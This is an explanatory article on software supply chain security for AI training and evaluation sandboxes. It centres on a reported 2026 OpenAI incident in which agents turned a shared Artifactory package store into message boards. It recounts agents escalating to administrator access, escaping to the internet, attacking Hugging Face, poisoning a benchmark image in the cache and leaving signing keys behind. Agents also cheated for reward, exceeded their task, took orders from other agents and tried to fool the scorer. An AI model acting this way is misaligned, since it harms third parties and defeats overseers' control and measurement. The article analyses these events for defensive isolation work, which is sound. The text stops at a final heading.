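# Isolating AI evaluation and training environments with software supply chain security practice

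## Packages, artifact stores and the three environments they connect

Most programs depend on code written by other people. A developer who writes a hundred lines of Python usually relies on dozens of packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that companies and volunteers publish on public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A program called an installer downloads them by name. The software supply chain is everything between a package's author and the machine that runs it, including source code, build machines, registries, mirrors and caches. Supply chain security is the practice of preventing anyone from replacing or tampering with packages along the way.

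AI agents now use this chain heavily. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and install packages. Developers execute its commands in a sandbox, a restricted computer environment, and usually give each run (one agent's attempt at one task) its own sandbox. But the sandboxes at one company often get their software from the same artifact store, a server that holds packages, container images, datasets or model files for many users. This sharing proved risky in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes, by Greenblatt's (2026) count, helped each other cheat through a message board improvised in the company's package store.

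### Training, evaluation and production

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever scored well. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese lab DeepSeek does this. In the first step, the rollout, the current model works in a sandbox, reading files, issuing commands and looking at the output. The training system then scores the attempt, for instance by the share of tests that pass. Finally, the algorithm changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

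In Amazon's version for coding tasks, described in *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a bug report and a code repository and works on them in one sandbox. When it stops, the trainer extracts its changes, applies them in a second sandbox, runs the tests there and uses the result as the reward.

Evaluation follows nearly the same path as training, except that the score measures the model and isn't used to update its weights. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark built from real GitHub issues, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. The same benchmark can also be used for training, and Yan and colleagues took their workload measurements from 122 training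 runs on SWE-bench Verified.

In production, the agent works on a customer's code for that customer. Anthropic starts each cloud session of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a fresh virtual machine with the user's repository already copied in. The blog essay *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* argues that one infrastructure tends to serve all of these purposes, and that the check used to decide whether a model may ship is often also used as a training reward. DeepSeek at least partly fits this description, since one platform has handled the sandboxes for both training and evaluation from its V3.2 model to V4.1.

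All three environments need to install software because different tasks need different software. In one week, DeepSeek's container sandboxes used 11,266 base images and 102,171 separate workspaces, each with its own repository and dependencies. A single unit of the platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. Some software is installed before the work begins and some during it. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list dependency installation among the ordinary steps of a rollout in *LEGO-RL*, a training framework from Huawei.

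A developer can avoid much of this by packing everything into the sandbox in advance and cutting the network. Du and colleagues pack the test dependencies into the task's image, and Amazon's default for software tasks blocks all outgoing connections. Cutting the network has a small drawback, which is that it can change test results. When Yan and colleagues checked 500 reference solutions under different conditions, 11 received a different verdict once they denied outbound traffic. Production systems often allow network access only during setup. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of its coding agent Codex has network access while the specified dependencies are installed, and then the agent works offline unless the user decides otherwise.

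### The path of a package request

Suppose an agent repairing a spreadsheet program decides it needs a library called tabfix (an invented name) and runs the installer. The installer is configured to use a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of public packages, so it sends the request there instead of to PyPI. The request usually includes a credential that identifies an account.

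The mirror checks its storage. If an earlier run requested the same version of tabfix, the mirror returns the stored copy and nothing leaves the company. Otherwise, a mirror that works as a pull-through cache downloads the file from the public registry, stores a copy and passes the file on. JFrog's *Remote Repositories*, part of the manual for the artifact store Artifactory, describes a cache that starts empty and fills only as clients make requests, and Google Cloud documents the same sequence for its own product. The installer then unpacks tabfix in the sandbox and repeats the procedure for every package tabfix depends on.

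Reading, writing and triggering a fetch are separate powers along this path. In JFrog's permission scheme, an account with the Read permission can download only what the cache already holds. An account needs the Deploy/Cache permission to make the store fetch something new. JFrog's *How does the Deploy permission relate to remote repositories* explains that this permission lets the account add content to the cache only from the outside source, not upload its own files. Uploads go to the repositories that a company keeps for its own files, and one store commonly hosts both kinds of repository.

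| Place | Who can read | Who can write | Who can trigger a fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox disk | The agent in that run; the trainer or grader | The same | The agent, by running the installer |
| Mirror's cache of public packages | Accounts with Read | The store itself, from the outside source | Accounts with Deploy/Cache |
| Company's own repository | Accounts with Read | Accounts with Deploy; replacing a release also takes Delete/Overwrite | Nobody: it has no outside source |
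| Public registry | Anyone, for public packages | Publishers with an account there | The mirror, on a client's behalf |

These permissions belong to accounts, so they separate runs only if each run has its own account. A thousand sandboxes that share one credential all act as the same user, with the same permissions.

OpenAI put mirrors between its sandboxes and the public registries for two reasons, according to its technical report on the 2026 incident: agents could install what they needed with less direct contact with the outside, and the system ran more reliably. Huang and colleagues point out that when a service such as a package mirror fails, agents fail tasks they could have done, which corrupts the reward or the test score. Demand also comes in bursts, with up to 32,000 sandboxes for a single DeepSeek job. A mirror also lets the operator set rules for package access. DeepSeek's training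 software can allow PyPI and refuse npm for a given task, and Artifactory has an offline setting that restricts the store to serving copies it already has.

A mirror limits a sandbox's access to the internet but doesn't eliminate it. If the sandbox can trigger a fetch, an agent inside it can make a machine with outside access send a request and can choose part of what that request contains.

### Tags, digests, signatures and provenance

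Security practice has tools for establishing what an artifact is and where it came from. In the spreadsheet task, for example, the designers pack the operating system files, Python, tabfix and the broken program into a container image, a template from which a machine can start any number of identical sandboxes. They name it `sheet-task:v1`. Here `v1` is a tag, a label that its owner can later move to different contents. The image also has a digest, a cryptographic hash of its exact bytes, which changes if even one byte changes.

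To build the image, the designers used a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package, usually with its digest: tabfix 1.4.2, say, and the three packages that it needs. Requesting items in this exact way is called pinning, and an installer that checks the digests will refuse a substitute. When the build finishes, the build service computes a signature over the image's digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved precisely these bytes. Provenance is the record of how the image came about: which version of the source code, which lock file, which build service. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. It may carry the provenance, or it may carry a test result, for instance that the reference solution passes the task's tests and an empty answer fails them. (Amazon runs that check before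 training, and it caught two SWE-bench Verified tasks that an empty answer could pass.)

When a client requests an image by tag rather than by digest, Docker's pull-through cache checks the public source for a newer version. This helps deliver security fixes, but two runs an hour apart may receive different contents under the same tag, which makes their results harder to compare. Yan and colleagues used digests throughout their experiments so that the agent's sandbox and the grading sandbox came from the same image.

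None of these tools checks whether an artifact's contents are appropriate. An image can have the right digest, a valid signature and complete provenance, and still contain the answer to the task in a folder someone forgot to delete.

### Four flows to control

Isolation has to limit what outside code enters a sandbox, what data leaves it, how one run can affect another, and how one environment can affect another. A control that handles one of these may have no effect on the others.

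Most supply chain tools exist to control outside code coming in, and the usual fear is a malicious package. In training and evaluation, a genuine package can also do damage, because it may contain the solution to the task. Huang and colleagues found agents searching for finished versions of the code they were supposed to write. The agents installed newer releases of packages and retrieved code through a Go language mirror, and all of these downloads would have passed a signature check.

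An open internet connection is the most obvious way for data to leave. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which planted instructions lead Codex to run a script that sends the user's latest commit message to a stranger's server. GitHub puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall for this reason, but by default the firewall allows access to a list of hosts from which the agent can download dependencies. Anthropic protects API keys that users store as network secrets by keeping them outside the virtual machine. A proxy attaches a key to approved requests only after they have left the machine, so nothing inside it can leak the key. The proxy never attaches these keys to requests bound for the main public package registries. Such rules need testing. At Amazon, six sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access all reached the internet in a live check because the component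 that created them had not installed the block.

A run in one sandbox can directly affect a run in another. Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated container on the same cluster could issue commands inside their sandboxes, and they note that such access to a grading sandbox could change the reward. They now require a separate token for each sandbox. *InfiX-V1* (2026), which reports over 100,000 sandboxes across training and evaluation, describes stronger isolation, with each task in a small virtual machine that has its own network rules and isolated credentials.

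Runs can also affect each other through the artifact store, however strong their sandboxes are and even if no agent intends harm. By default, Artifactory caches a "not found" response for 1,800 seconds, so if one run requests a package a minute before it is published, other runs may be unable to get it for the next half hour. Claude Code's cloud sessions share files more safely. Files installed by a setup script are saved in a snapshot that later sessions start from, but packages the agent adds during a session stay in that session, so they don't reach other agents.

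The same logic applies between environments. DeepSeek has agents build new task environments on the platform where other agents will train and take tests. To keep the reference answers from reaching those other agents, it gives the builders separate accounts and deletes what they leave behind before it packages the image. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* proposes a general rule that branches of an experiment must not share changeable state unless the design calls for it. By that standard, a folder that training, evaluation and production can all write to is a much larger concern than a read-only package they all use.

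### Data leaks and behaviour leaks

A data leak moves files, credentials or answers across a boundary. An operator who finds one can delete the file, replace the credential and discard the invalidated scores. In a behaviour leak, training changes the model's weights by rewarding some way of acting, and the model keeps acting that way in evaluation or production, even if no trace of the original file exists there.

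The arithmetic of training shows how this happens. In the method that Du and colleagues use, the model makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt *i* earns a reward *rᵢ* of 0 or 1. The algorithm then computes

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *m*) / (*s* + δ),

where *m* is the group's average reward, *s* its standard deviation and δ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive *A* makes the steps of that attempt more probable in future, and a negative one makes them less so. Take eight attempts at a task that the model cannot solve. If all eight fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing. If one of them finds the answer in a shared cache, its *A* is about 2.5 and the others get about −0.35. The only lesson in the whole group is now to do what that one attempt did, searching the cache included. The formula contains no term for how the agent got the answer.

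OpenAI believes that something like this preceded its 2026 incident. In rare cases during training, agents had used improvised channels to collaborate, and training reinforced the practice, which "likely" made a message board in the package store a more obvious idea during evaluation. OpenAI based this on reading the models' written reasoning afterwards, without a comparison model that had never encountered such channels, so "likely" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. If the account is right, wiping the store between training and evaluation would have removed the old messages but not the models' tendency to write new ones.

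### Protecting the store from its user

Engineers developed supply chain security, including digests, signatures and provenance, to protect users who want the genuine package from outsiders who try to slip in a false one. An agent in a sandbox is also a user, but it may prioritize getting the benchmark's answer over getting a clean copy of tabfix, and it may have permission to write where others read. This raises the question of whether the same practices can also protect the store, and every other run that relies on it, from the agent.

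A public build service also runs code it has no reason to trust. SLSA, a set of graded security rules for such services, requires at its stricter levels that one build be unable to influence another. But unlike a build, which follows a prewritten script, an agent chooses each request based on the last reply, and it may already have learned that searching the store is useful.

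## OpenAI's shared package store, May to July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They organised the attack on a message board they had built inside the server that supplied their software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training had built the first such board there in May, and OpenAI had accidentally erased it two days before the second appeared. The sequence is therefore a rough test of whether what passes between environments is carried in files or in the model itself.

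### One store for many sandboxes

OpenAI gave each training and evaluation run its own container and separately controlled the network rules, which varied by task. OpenAI intended some containers to have no internet access and no tools, while others had a limited browser or could install packages. Packages came from internal mirrors, including a self-hosted copy of JFrog's Artifactory. Some tasks could also use WebCache, a service that supplied web pages under central rules.

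The containers could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet. Many containers logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so it couldn't distinguish between them. That credential allowed writing as well as reading.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents could also see which packages other agents had fetched from the store, so they could tell that others were using it before any agent sent a message. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to 13.

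OpenAI trains its models to work together on some tasks, for which it provides a collaboration tool that lets an agent delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them. Most tasks don't include the tool, and OpenAI expects each agent to work on those alone.

### A message board that needed no vulnerability

OpenAI can confirm that an agent wrote a file to the store as early as April 20, three weeks before any agent used the store to send a message. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that relied on several Google Drive links. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible to complete as set, because the agent had no internet access. After searching at length for a workaround, the agent tried to make the store fetch outside material. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

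On May 12, another agent in training was missing a protein database file. It guessed that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it wrote a note into the store asking others to upload it. In its written reasoning, it judged a reply unlikely. The next day, other agents exploring the store began finding notes like this, and over time they added their own requests and answers.

The agents didn't need a vulnerability to do this. OpenAI had given them the shared credential so they could install packages, and they used it to write notes. The account was authorized and had permission to write every note, so a tool that looks for break-ins would have found nothing to report. Digests and signatures wouldn't have helped either, since no installer ever ran on the notes.

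### From the board to the internet

On May 26, agents got out of their sandboxes and reached the internet through the store. They used a flaw in Artifactory to make it send web requests for them, relying partly on information from the board, which had started as a place to ask for missing files.

Other agents got around their restrictions the same day without using the store. They used WebCache and six access tokens that had leaked onto the public internet to reach Hugging Face, where they set up a small relay application. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack, but it shows that Artifactory wasn't the only shared service agents could use in unintended ways.

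Around this time, an internal OpenAI team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI went ahead with training new models. On June 11, it began training the research model that would later drive the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws its chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI never intended to release this model and trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other abilities. During training, the model had access to the store and could benefit from messages that earlier models had left there.

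The next escalation came during an evaluation on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. On June 26, agents working on the benchmark found a fault in how Artifactory renewed credentials, which let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's. Within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts. By June 29 they were running their own code on the store.

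At the investigators' request, OpenAI shared the transcript of the agent it believes got administrator access first. Wijk and colleagues read in it that the agent had come across a bulletin board and realised that agents with different tasks were using it to help one another. So by late June, agents under evaluation were getting information through a practice that began among agents in training, on a server that both groups used. This is a data leak between the two environments, and showing this doesn't require a theory of what the model had learned.

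On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and correctly recognised that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, and the agents carried on until their traffic overloaded the store late on July 4.

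### The rebuild and the July board

The outage led to a proper investigation. On July 5, responders found an administrator-level compromise, including an unauthorised user and repositories that nobody at OpenAI had created. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A new copy of Artifactory came online early on July 6. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new containers, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the types of request agents could make.

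These repairs addressed the break-in but not the communication between runs, because the leaders responsible for the response were not aware of the board or its significance. The rebuild erased the messages only as a side effect, and all sandboxes still shared a store where one run could leave something for another to read.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7 and launched tens of thousands of agents. Just after midnight UTC, agents reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt store. By that evening they had a new message board made of empty directories. An agent would post a message by creating a directory with a name that was effectively a sentence, and other agents would read it by listing the directories.

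| | May board | July board |
|---|---|---|
| First message | May 12 | July 8 |
| Where agents put the text | Inside files and, by late June, in the descriptive fields attached to files | In the names of directories |
| Access it needed | The shared credential | No more than installing packages requires |
| Who used it | Agents in training, later also agents in evaluation | Agents in evaluation |
| How it ended | OpenAI erased it in the rebuild of July 5 and 6 | OpenAI disabled 311 repositories used for messages on July 20 |

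Removing the shared credential didn't prevent the July board because the store let agents create directories without logging in. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents needed only the permissions required to install packages, and Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep users from communicating through it.

The agents also found less popular channels in the same store. In one, they requested pages with invented names from an outside site, and the cache recorded those names. If the store keeps a visible record of each user's requests, an account with permission to trigger a fetch can write to that record, and so can send messages even if it can't upload files.

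### What the agents passed to each other

The roughly 1,200 agents on the July board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Around 95% of all agents on the board ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

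The agents got around the short length of directory names by cutting files into pieces, encoding each piece as a name and writing scripts to reassemble the files. The board contained roughly 1.2 million entries, most of them pieces of about 6,000 files, including programs and compressed archives.

The message counts are more reliable than the accounts of the agents' goals. Wijk and colleagues counted messages by matching patterns in a copy of the store's contents. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to interpret the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The researchers caught these agents making errors and say they probably missed others.

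Most of the board's users were working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Part of the difference may be that an agent can stop once it solves its task, while one that can't solve it may keep searching for days. OpenAI also found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to use the board.

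Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting the target program. But they concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find solutions online, while the investigators say in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) that the main reason for the attack was to learn about the scorer in order to trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked which flaw an agent had used, and the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

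The store let agents work together on the attack. On July 10, an agent found 14 leaked Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose its confidential settings, including production credentials. Those credentials were on the board 26 minutes later. An agent in a separate evaluation took one, used it to obtain cloud storage credentials, and reported that they worked. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent used another from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models.

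News of the breakthrough raised the share of active agents taking part in the attack from about 20% to over 90%. Within 13 hours of first running a command on a Hugging Face server, agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ultimately ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

On July 12, an agent also used the store as a relay to bring a 731-megabyte private file into OpenAI's container environment, where OpenAI tests models. The file contained private test material from CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. Even runs that never accessed the file were no longer independent of one another, because the scores of agents on the board partly reflected what hundreds of other agents had discovered, including agents with different tasks and a different underlying model.

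The agents attacked the store itself too, substituting a benchmark image in its cache and leaving behind keys that a later model used.

OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for a week. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI wrote the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data had been affected. On July 19, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network started an investigation that linked the intrusion to OpenAI a day later. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

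### Did the behaviour come from training?

The July board is harder to explain than the leak of credentials. OpenAI had wiped the store, yet about a day after the evaluations resumed, agents were again using it to communicate. OpenAI points out that these agents ran on a model it had trained while the May board existed, which fits its theory that they learned the behaviour in training.

To test this, OpenAI reviewed its training records using monitors that read the models' reasoning. In one of the training experiments behind the research model, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing other agents data they weren't meant to have, increased sharply.

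One of OpenAI's examples shows how training can encourage probing. An agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a simulated social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more power over the machine than it needed, and used this to change the time directly. It received a positive reward, which reinforced the search for excess privileges along with everything else it had done.

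One would expect these trends if training taught the behaviour, but they could have other causes. A model becomes more capable during training, so it may get better at finding hidden channels even if no reward ever depended on one. If the experiment ran while agents were filling the May board, as the dates suggest, later agents also had more messages to find and more data to pass on. A rise in serious communication could then partly reflect the growth of the board instead of a change in the model. OpenAI also tuned its monitors, with hindsight, to recognise the kinds of conduct seen in the incident, which helps to find cases but makes the search less neutral.

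The timing of events after the rebuild adds a little support to the idea that agents learned the habit in training. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed less than 12 hours after it came online, before OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. But OpenAI doesn't identify the source, and an agent that had been running since before the rebuild could have retried what had worked earlier.

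The transcript of the agent that founded the main July board looks more like fresh discovery. As Wijk and colleagues reconstruct it, the agent noticed that it could browse the store and create directories, and experimented with this in the hope of finding code or other information that would help it cheat. About seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it realised that directory names could carry a request for help to other agents, which it treated as a new and interesting idea. It was unaware that agents had started a smaller board elsewhere in the store about five hours before, so the two groups evidently arrived at much the same idea separately.

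This evidence isn't decisive, because a model doesn't need to remember its training to be influenced by it. An agent can seem surprised by an idea even if training made it a hundred times more likely to come up with that idea.

The number of agents makes the July board weaker evidence still. If each of *N* agents independently has a probability *p* of starting a board, the chance that at least one does so is

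1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With 20,000 agents, the chance of a new board is about 86% if *p* is 1 in 10,000 and practically 100% if *p* is 1 in 100. A new board was likely in either case, so its appearance is weak evidence that training had raised *p* from the lower figure to the higher one. The research model's 95% share also doesn't show that it was more inclined to communicate than GPT-5.6 Sol, because that share depends on how many agents ran on each model.

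*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents on a web research task that left one another answers on old public wikis. They made test edits on May 11, a day before the first note in the package store, and about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. This timing suggests that the agents didn't learn to communicate from the package store. Both behaviors could have an earlier cause, and OpenAI suspects its training with the official collaboration tool, in which agents earn rewards for working with other agents. Or capable agents may keep rediscovering that they can pass messages through anything they can all write to. Willison raises the possibility that training also taught the model which wiki to visit, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

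An ablation, meaning a comparison in which the suspected cause is removed, could separate these explanations. OpenAI could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the shared store and one with a separate store for each run, and count how often each copy's agents start a board in an empty store. A third copy, trained without the collaboration tool, would test OpenAI's theory. OpenAI has published no such experiment, and it has since locked away the research model's checkpoints. METR and Redwood's investigation can't settle the question because its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The record establishes that messages crossed from training to evaluation in June. It is plausible that a learned behaviour crossed in July, and OpenAI's measurements make this more plausible, but nobody has shown that it did.

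### Poor segregation or bad conduct

Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was an ordinary security failure. OpenAI put agents trained to find vulnerabilities into an environment that wasn't built to contain hostile code, and gave them all access to one server with an internet connection. Engineers have known for decades that sandboxes fail, which is why web browsers have further defences in case an attacker escapes one. On this view, much of what OpenAI reports as a capability of its models came from both the models and a badly divided environment.

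The May board is the best evidence for Horatau's diagnosis. It required no hacking skill, only the write access that OpenAI had granted, and a separate store for each run would have prevented it regardless of what the agents wanted. By the time of the July board, OpenAI had fixed the known faults, and the agents got around the repairs in a day or so. This doesn't count against the diagnosis, because OpenAI had kept the store shared and so had not yet tried the remedy that the diagnosis implies.

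Others emphasize the models' conduct more. OpenAI accepts that its security was inadequate but also lists four faults in how the models behaved: cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, the task instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified flaw in the target program. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt, so outsiders can't check the wording. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and wrong. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack took part in it.

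Social pressure seems to have played a part. One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents read the same board and refused to take part, including one that called the others' activity "clearly unethical". Poor segregation made the attack possible, but it doesn't explain why only some agents took part, since those that refused had the same access.

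In tests after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. This is encouraging for production, where those protections are normally present, but less so for evaluation, where OpenAI deliberately leaves out some safeguards to measure a model's maximum capability.

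An operator therefore has good reason to begin with segregation. It works regardless of why an agent misbehaves, and engineers can test it directly by trying to pass a message from one run to another. But they have to find every channel, and the wikis show how easy it is to miss one. As Willison reads the evidence, the sandbox in that case relied on the assumption that a request to read a web page can't change it, but on some old wikis it can. Similarly, a request for a page from the package store could leave a message in the cache. Overlooking such a channel is riskier when a model is more inclined to look for one.

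## A substituted benchmark image and keys left in the cache

OpenAI's package store carried the agents' messages, but it mainly supplied software for other runs to execute. Starting on July 9, 2026, some agents tried to change what it supplied, and they put their own container image in the store under the name of a trusted benchmark image. Agents also left behind material that let a different model take control of the store on July 19.

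### A false image under a trusted name

In ExploitGym, the program that an agent must attack runs in its own container, called the target, separate from the agent's sandbox. Agents expected the scorer to reject a flag they had merely calculated, so some decided to change the target instead. According to Wijk and colleagues, these agents built altered versions of many target programs in which the intended flaw did lead to the flag.

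They then needed the evaluation system to run an altered version. OpenAI reports that agents used leaked credentials to place an image in someone else's account at an outside registry. One run then exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to make the store fetch that image and file it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image, a technique called cache poisoning. Later requests for the trusted image could have returned the agents' version. If an agent's target had started from that version, the agent could have run any command on the target, which would have been enough to complete the task.

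Normally, an account that can trigger a fetch cannot choose where the store puts the result. The flaw removed this restriction, so an account with permission to fetch could also overwrite existing entries.

OpenAI confirmed that the cache held the agents' image under the trusted name, but found no evidence that any workload pulled or ran it. Wijk and colleagues worked from transcripts and board messages, without direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They also concluded that agents had apparently loaded altered targets into the cache, and they never saw an agent get the store to serve one. OpenAI had direct access, but its report doesn't identify the records it searched. Agents had administrator access to the store from July 13, so any records kept on the store itself are less reliable after that date.

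The agents' main obstacle was that their targets were already running, and a cached image takes effect only when a new container starts from it. They recruited agents that had little budget left to take down their own targets, which would almost certainly make those agents fail their tasks. One coordinator approved a test on the condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath". Others tried to predict when OpenAI's system would next reset its containers, and one called for altered images to be ready by a certain time, but no reset came then. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent had others search that company's network for a way to reset the targets.

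Wijk and colleagues think the plan may have been unworkable, because the evaluation may never have fetched its targets from that cache. OpenAI, which knows its own system better, writes in its report that a newly started target could have pulled the substitute image. It doesn't mention any digest or signature check that would have blocked it.

### The same request by tag and by digest

Suppose someone does the same to `sheet-task:v1`, the invented image for the spreadsheet task. The genuine image's digest begins with `4be1`, and the digest of the substitute, which contains the finished answer, begins with `c07d`. The launcher, the program that starts the sandboxes, is about to download the image from the store.

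The download begins with a manifest, a short file that lists the parts of the image and the digest of each part. The digest of the whole image is the hash of this manifest.

If the launcher requests `sheet-task:v1`, the store looks up that tag and returns the substitute's manifest. The launcher downloads the parts and checks each one against the manifest. They all match because whoever built the substitute also wrote its manifest. The sandbox starts without an error, and the agent inside it has the answer.

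If the launcher requests the image with digest `4be1…`, the store may still return the substitute, but the launcher hashes the manifest, gets `c07d…` and stops. To get past this check, an attacker would need a different image with the same digest. With SHA-256, the usual hash function, finding one by trial would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. The store can still fail to deliver the image, but then the operator sees a failed run instead of a false score.

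This check applies only when the container starts. On July 19, an agent took over its own live target in ExploitGym and replaced the services through which agents connected to it. The target's image could have been genuine, in which case this check would not have detected the change.

### Where the list of trusted digests is kept

The launcher has to get the correct digest, `4be1…`, from somewhere. If it reads the digest from a file in the same store as the image, an administrator of the store can change both. The launcher then requests and receives `c07d…`, and the check passes. The check shows that the image matches the file, but not that the task's designers approved either one. This matters in OpenAI's case because agents gained administrator access to the store on June 26, July 13 and July 19.

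An attacker may not need the administrator account. Installers often read a package's digest from the store's index, which is part of the package's metadata. Mascellino (2026), in *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks*, reported two flaws that let attackers poison package metadata across repositories. JFrog says a low-privileged user can exploit one flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-69106. (A CVE number identifies a known flaw in a public catalogue.) An installer that uses a poisoned index checks the store's file against a false digest from the same store. A lock file avoids this if its author recorded the digests before the poisoning and keeps the lock file outside the store.

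The list therefore belongs somewhere the store's administrator can't edit, such as the launcher's own configuration. Alternatively, the designers can sign the list and leave it in the store, since an administrator without their private key can't forge the signature. The launcher must then get the designers' public key from somewhere the administrator can't edit, or the administrator could replace the key, the list and the image together. The signed list also needs a version number or an expiry date for the launcher to check, because an administrator could put back an old list whose signature is still valid.

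The agents had the same problem on their own message board. After one of them accidentally impersonated another on July 13, they began signing messages. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that posted public keys, and 429 signed messages. But the agents posted the keys on the same open board, so a valid signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first claimed that name. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

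Keeping the list on another server may not be enough either. According to OpenAI, agents that took control of the store on July 19 also gained access to its cloud systems. They read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored credentials, including the store's master keys and credentials for a security monitoring tool. They also took access tokens for the system that builds and tests software. If OpenAI had kept a signing key for benchmark images in that service, the agents might have obtained it too. The list and its key need to be inaccessible from every machine and account that an attacker could reach through a compromised store.

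### The keys left in the cache

When a user logs in, Artifactory issues a token that states who the user is and what they may do, and signs it with a private key. Artifactory checks this signature on later requests. Anyone who has the key can sign a token that names them as an administrator, and Artifactory will accept it.

On July 13, agents used a flaw in how Artifactory processes Ruby packages to run their own code on the store, and copied this key. At some point, agents also left signing-key material in the cache, along with code for producing tokens and what was needed to decrypt the key material. Anyone could read these parts of the cache without logging in.

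On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation run found the material, decrypted the key and created a new administrator token. They ran on a different internal model. It was from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running on the store because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted.

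The July 13 agents needed a new vulnerability to get the key, but the July 19 agents only had to find and use material that others had left. If that material came from the July 13 theft, as seems likely, fixing the Ruby flaw afterward would not have stopped them. The store's signature check would not have stopped them either, because the new token's signature was valid.

OpenAI gave each run a fresh container with a clean disk, but if a container connects to a store that has been running for two weeks, the agent can also reach whatever earlier runs left there. OpenAI started the store empty on July 6, and by July 20 the part of the cache that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and directories. From an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the non-message entries looked like ordinary use of a package cache.

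The store also preserved information within a single run. When OpenAI's system reset a container, it also returned the agent's memory to an earlier point, but the messages on the board remained. One agent found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. Agents seem to have started backing up their notes on the board because messages there survived resets.

To start a run fresh, an operator therefore has to reset both the container and every store that earlier runs could write to.

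### JFrog's fixes and the flaws that followed

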